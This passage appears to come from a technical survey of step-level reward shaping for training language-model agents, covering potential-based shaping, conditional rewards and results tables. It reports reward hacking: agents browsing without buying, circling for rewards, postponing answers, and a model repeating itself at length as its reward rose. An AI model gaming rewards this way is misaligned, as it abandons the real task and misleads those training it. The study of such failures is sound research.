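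### Long, easy openings

The problem grows when the credit depends on the number of valid steps. If each valid step earns 0.02 whatever the final result, plan A needs only eleven more opening steps than plan B to earn more on average, even though it succeeds 20 percentage points less often. The agent doesn't have to pad plan A for this to happen, because all eleven extra steps could be necessary.

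The closest evidence is the collapse of Chen and colleagues' shopping agent, which earned credit for browsing without buying anything. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case from a boat-racing game. The agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning, so it circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race.

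Both cases show agents abandoning the goal for easier rewards. The agents weren't choosing between two complete plans with known success rates, so these cases don't show that an agent would choose plan A over plan B. A direct test could keep both success rates fixed and vary only the number of easy opening steps. Nobody seems to have published such a test for language-model agents.

### Settling on a wrong diagnosis

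After reading the first relevant file, a coding agent can accept the first plausible explanation of a bug or run a check that would distinguish it from other explanations. If it accepts the explanation, it then takes ordinary steps such as editing the file and running the tests. If a reward rule judges these steps by their form, the agent earns credit for them even when the explanation is wrong. An agent that runs the check first may run out of ideas before it edits anything and earn much less.

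This incentive is weaker if a judge marks the mistaken explanation as the first error, because credit stops there. But the judges in Shen and colleagues' study often marked a step after the decisive one, so crediting everything before their marks would have rewarded the decisive step in 54% of the marked runs. If committing early corresponds to plan A and c is 0.54, A earns 0.49 at α = 0.5, just below B's 0.50. These numbers come from different settings, so they only illustrate how much the incentive depends on accurate marks.

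No experiment seems to have tested whether prefix credit makes agents commit earlier. Researchers could test this by training one agent with the credit and one without, then counting how many explanations each checks before its first edit.

### Putting off the risky step

An agent eventually has to take a step that could be wrong, such as giving an answer or submitting a fix. Suppose this step has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, it earns nothing, but the steps before it earn 0.5. The agent can take the risky step now or do something harmless first, such as another search.

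| Next step | If the attempt succeeds | If it fails | Expected credit for that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risky step | 1 | 0, because this step is the error | 0.40 |
| A harmless step, then the risky one | 1 | 0.5, because this step came before the error | 0.70 |

The chance of success is the same in both rows, so any positive α makes postponing look better. After the harmless step, the agent faces the same choice again and may keep postponing until it reaches the step limit. VPPO gives no reward for the last part of the prefix, which removes the advantage of one short delay but not of a long one.

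Chen and colleagues' search agent, which almost never answered, behaved as this calculation predicts. However, searching earned credit and answering did not, so the agent could have learned to keep searching even if answering had carried no risk. Easy questions could help separate the two explanations. If q is the chance that the risky step succeeds, postponing it adds (1 − q)α, which falls from 0.30 to 0.025 when q rises from 40% to 95%. An agent deterred by risk should therefore be less reluctant to answer when it is nearly certain of being right. Nobody seems to have compared the agent's reluctance on easy and hard questions.

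Course slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate the same worry with a bicycle that earns a reward for staying upright. If turning towards its destination could make it fall, riding in circles may be the best policy.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, so it learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

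Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each move loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns an extra 3. So a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. The agent gains 1 point on every round trip and can repeat it forever. Taking away 3 points for every move back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, the penalty for two moves.

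Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets it to 1, so the extra reward is just the change in potential. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum shrinks to

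$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can't affect which plan gets the most reward. The final potential can, because different plans may end in different states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The good one earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the bad one earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of zero and no discounting, the agent gets 110 for the good ending and 1,000 for the bad one.

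Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. For an AI agent, this has to include attempts that end because the agent reached its step limit. Otherwise an agent could build up potential and keep it by running out of steps.

Under this condition, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that it also preserves the ranking of all other policies, which the comparison between plans A and B requires. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

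Suppose plan A raises the potential from 0 to 0.5 by completing its opening steps. The agent gains 0.5 at that point and loses it again at the end, whether the attempt succeeds or fails:

| Reward rule | Plan A earns | Plan B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Outcome plus 0.5 for a late failure | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Outcome plus potential-based shaping | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The agent loses the credit when the attempt ends. Single steps can still earn credit, even on a route that leads nowhere. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that individual moves around a loop may each have a positive shaping reward. The guarantee is that no policy can raise its total by looping.

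*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a proof that its shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the shaping does not meet the condition on the final state. The potential is zero for the question but not for the finished response, so the shaping rewards add up to a bonus for the final response. By Grześ's argument, such a bonus can change which policy is best.

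### What help remains

If a failed attempt keeps no net credit, the benefit has to come from information that arrives earlier or with less noise. Suppose the potential in the billing example is the agent's true chance of success, which went from 25% to 40%, then to 5% and finally to zero. The failed attempt then produces these credits:

| Part of the attempt | Change in potential | Total from this part to the end |
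|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Blames the discount | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Everything after that | −0.05 | −0.05 |

A training method can credit a step with either the immediate change in potential or the total change from just before the step to the end of the attempt. The total for reproducing the bug is negative here because this attempt failed. In the 40% of attempts that succeed from that point, the total is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, so the average over many attempts is +0.15, the same as the immediate change. But the totals vary so much that about 43 attempts would be needed for an average of that size to be two standard errors above zero. The immediate change gives the right value in a single attempt if the potential is accurate.

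When the potential is wrong, crediting a step with the total change from that step to the end of the attempt is safer than crediting it with only its own change. Suppose an AI judge raises its estimate of success from 40% to 60% when the agent adopts the discount theory, which is wrong. Counting only that change gives the wrong diagnosis a credit of +0.20, and the blame falls on later steps, when the tests fail. Counting the total gives the diagnosis −0.40 in every failure and +0.60 in the 5% of attempts that still succeed, which averages −0.35 however much the judge's estimate rose at that step. So potential-based shaping protects against early commitment to a plausible mistake only if training counts everything that happens after the step.

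Several recent methods use the changes directly because they are less noisy:

- *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same states, and turns the difference between one state and the next into an advantage.
- *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trains a model to predict the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and compares the prediction before and after each step.
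- *TACO* (2026) applies a potential difference to agents that use tools. It describes the theorem as an argument that the approach is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole method, because its potential only approximates the state's value and it then normalises rewards as GRPO does.

PGPO bases its potentials on what happened in other attempts, so a persuasive mistake is less likely to distort them than to mislead a judge. The potentials are still noisy when few attempts reach a state.

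The choice matters most on tasks that the agent never solves. If a method uses totals, shaping doesn't change the average update from what the outcome reward gives, so on these tasks it stays at zero. If a method uses changes in potential, it can still push the agent towards states with a higher potential, but what the agent learns then depends entirely on the potential being right. No rule can both keep the average update the same as under the outcome reward and teach the agent something from tasks where the outcome reward teaches nothing.

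Shaping can help a different kind of learner find its first success. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for methods that store an estimated value for each action in each state, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates. If those estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Estimates that are too high encourage the learner to try new actions, which avoids this problem when each action always has the same result. A poor potential can therefore hurt learning even though the theorem still holds. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem covers the final result of learning but not its speed, and that a bad potential can steer exploration away from useful states.

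### Step credits that add up to the result

Some methods go further and replace the outcome reward with step credits that should add up to it, or to something close to it.

In conditional reward modelling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, developed for mathematics, a model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first error if all earlier steps were correct. The chance that the solution is still sound after t steps is the product of the chances that each step was correct. The method uses the logarithm of that product as the potential, so the reward for a step is

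$$r_t = \log\left(1 - h(t)\right)$$

If the model gives three steps error probabilities of 2%, 5% and 60%, their rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.92. No step can earn more than zero, so a failed attempt gets no bonus for a correct opening, and extra steps can't raise the total reward.

But the potential at the end of the solution isn't zero, so the theorem doesn't apply when the model trains on these rewards alone. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is correct, and this estimate replaces the check of the final answer. The logarithm also penalises low estimates disproportionately. Suppose the model gives every solution from one plan a 50% chance of being correct. For a second plan, it gives six solutions in ten a 99% chance and the other four a 1% chance. The second plan has the higher average estimate, 59.8%, but its average total reward is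 −1.85, compared with −0.69 for the first. If the estimates are accurate, training would favour the first plan although it succeeds less often.

The results in mathematics were nevertheless good. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of step reward and measured its accuracy in percent:

| Step reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six test sets |
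|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 36.9 |
| PURE, the minimum rule | 76.0 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 42.2 |
| Conditional | 77.8 | 43.3 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| PURE, plus checks of the final answers | 82.4 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 46.7 |
| Conditional, plus checks of the final answers | 80.4 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 49.7 |

With the ordinary PRM, the model gradually began repeating itself at length while its reward rose, which didn't happen with conditional rewards. Part of the conditional method's advantage over PURE is probably luck, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The method solved 13 of them without checks of the final answers but only 10 with them, even though more information about correct answers should not make a model worse.

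The method still depends on labels that mark the first wrong step, though it can work with fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the reward model with different numbers of these labels and used each version to choose the best of 128 solutions. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 56.6% with all the labels, 55.0% with half, 47.6% with a tenth and 38.2% with none.

The method would also need changes for agents, because it assumes that a solution can't recover from an error. The estimated chance of success can therefore only stay the same or fall from one step to the next, so an agent that undid a bad edit would get no credit for the repair.

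Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, use a method called Process Reward Learning to derive step rewards without training a separate reward model. The method starts from a common training objective that combines the outcome reward with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and divides it into signals for the intermediate steps. The result is essentially equivalent to the original objective, so an attempt earns no lasting bonus merely for failing late. However, the penalty favours plans that the reference model already tends to choose, so the objective isn't success alone. Yao and colleagues report that the method improved average accuracy and the share of problems that a model solved at least once in several attempts.

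For agents, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, trained a model to estimate how much each action contributes to the final result. They first had a 3-billion-parameter agent attempt every training task ten times. The estimator assigns a score to each action and learns to make the scores in an attempt add up to the actual result:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{c}_t \approx R$$

In a failed household task, R is zero. Picking up the right mug can still get a positive score, but other actions then have to get negative scores that cancel it. If the estimator is accurate, plan A correctly earns 0.30 and plan B earns 0.50. The sum alone doesn't determine which actions should get positive scores. The estimator has to learn which ones should by comparing many attempts in which the same actions led to different results.

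The full method also adds a bonus of 0.5 for every action that the environment can execute, and this bonus doesn't cancel. Ignoring any discounting, an ALFWorld agent that succeeds in eight steps would earn about 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, while one that performs twenty executable actions and fails would earn about 10. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts and delayed endings. Success still rose, perhaps because the agent had first learned to imitate successful attempts and reinforcement learning lasted only one pass through the data.

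| Training, tested on 134 new ALFWorld tasks | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward with PPO, a standard training method | 73.9% | 99 |
| Contribution scores only | 77.6% | 104 |
| Bonus for executable actions only | 77.6% | 104 |
| Both | 79.1% | 106 |

A gain of five tasks out of 134 is weak evidence that the contribution scores help, and the simple bonus did equally well. In the two other environments, the full method beat the next-best method by only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

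Wang and colleagues also tried dividing the final reward equally among an attempt's steps. These credits, too, add up to the final reward, so a failed attempt earns nothing and a plan gains nothing by failing late. But agents succeeded no more often than with PPO alone, because equal credits don't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.
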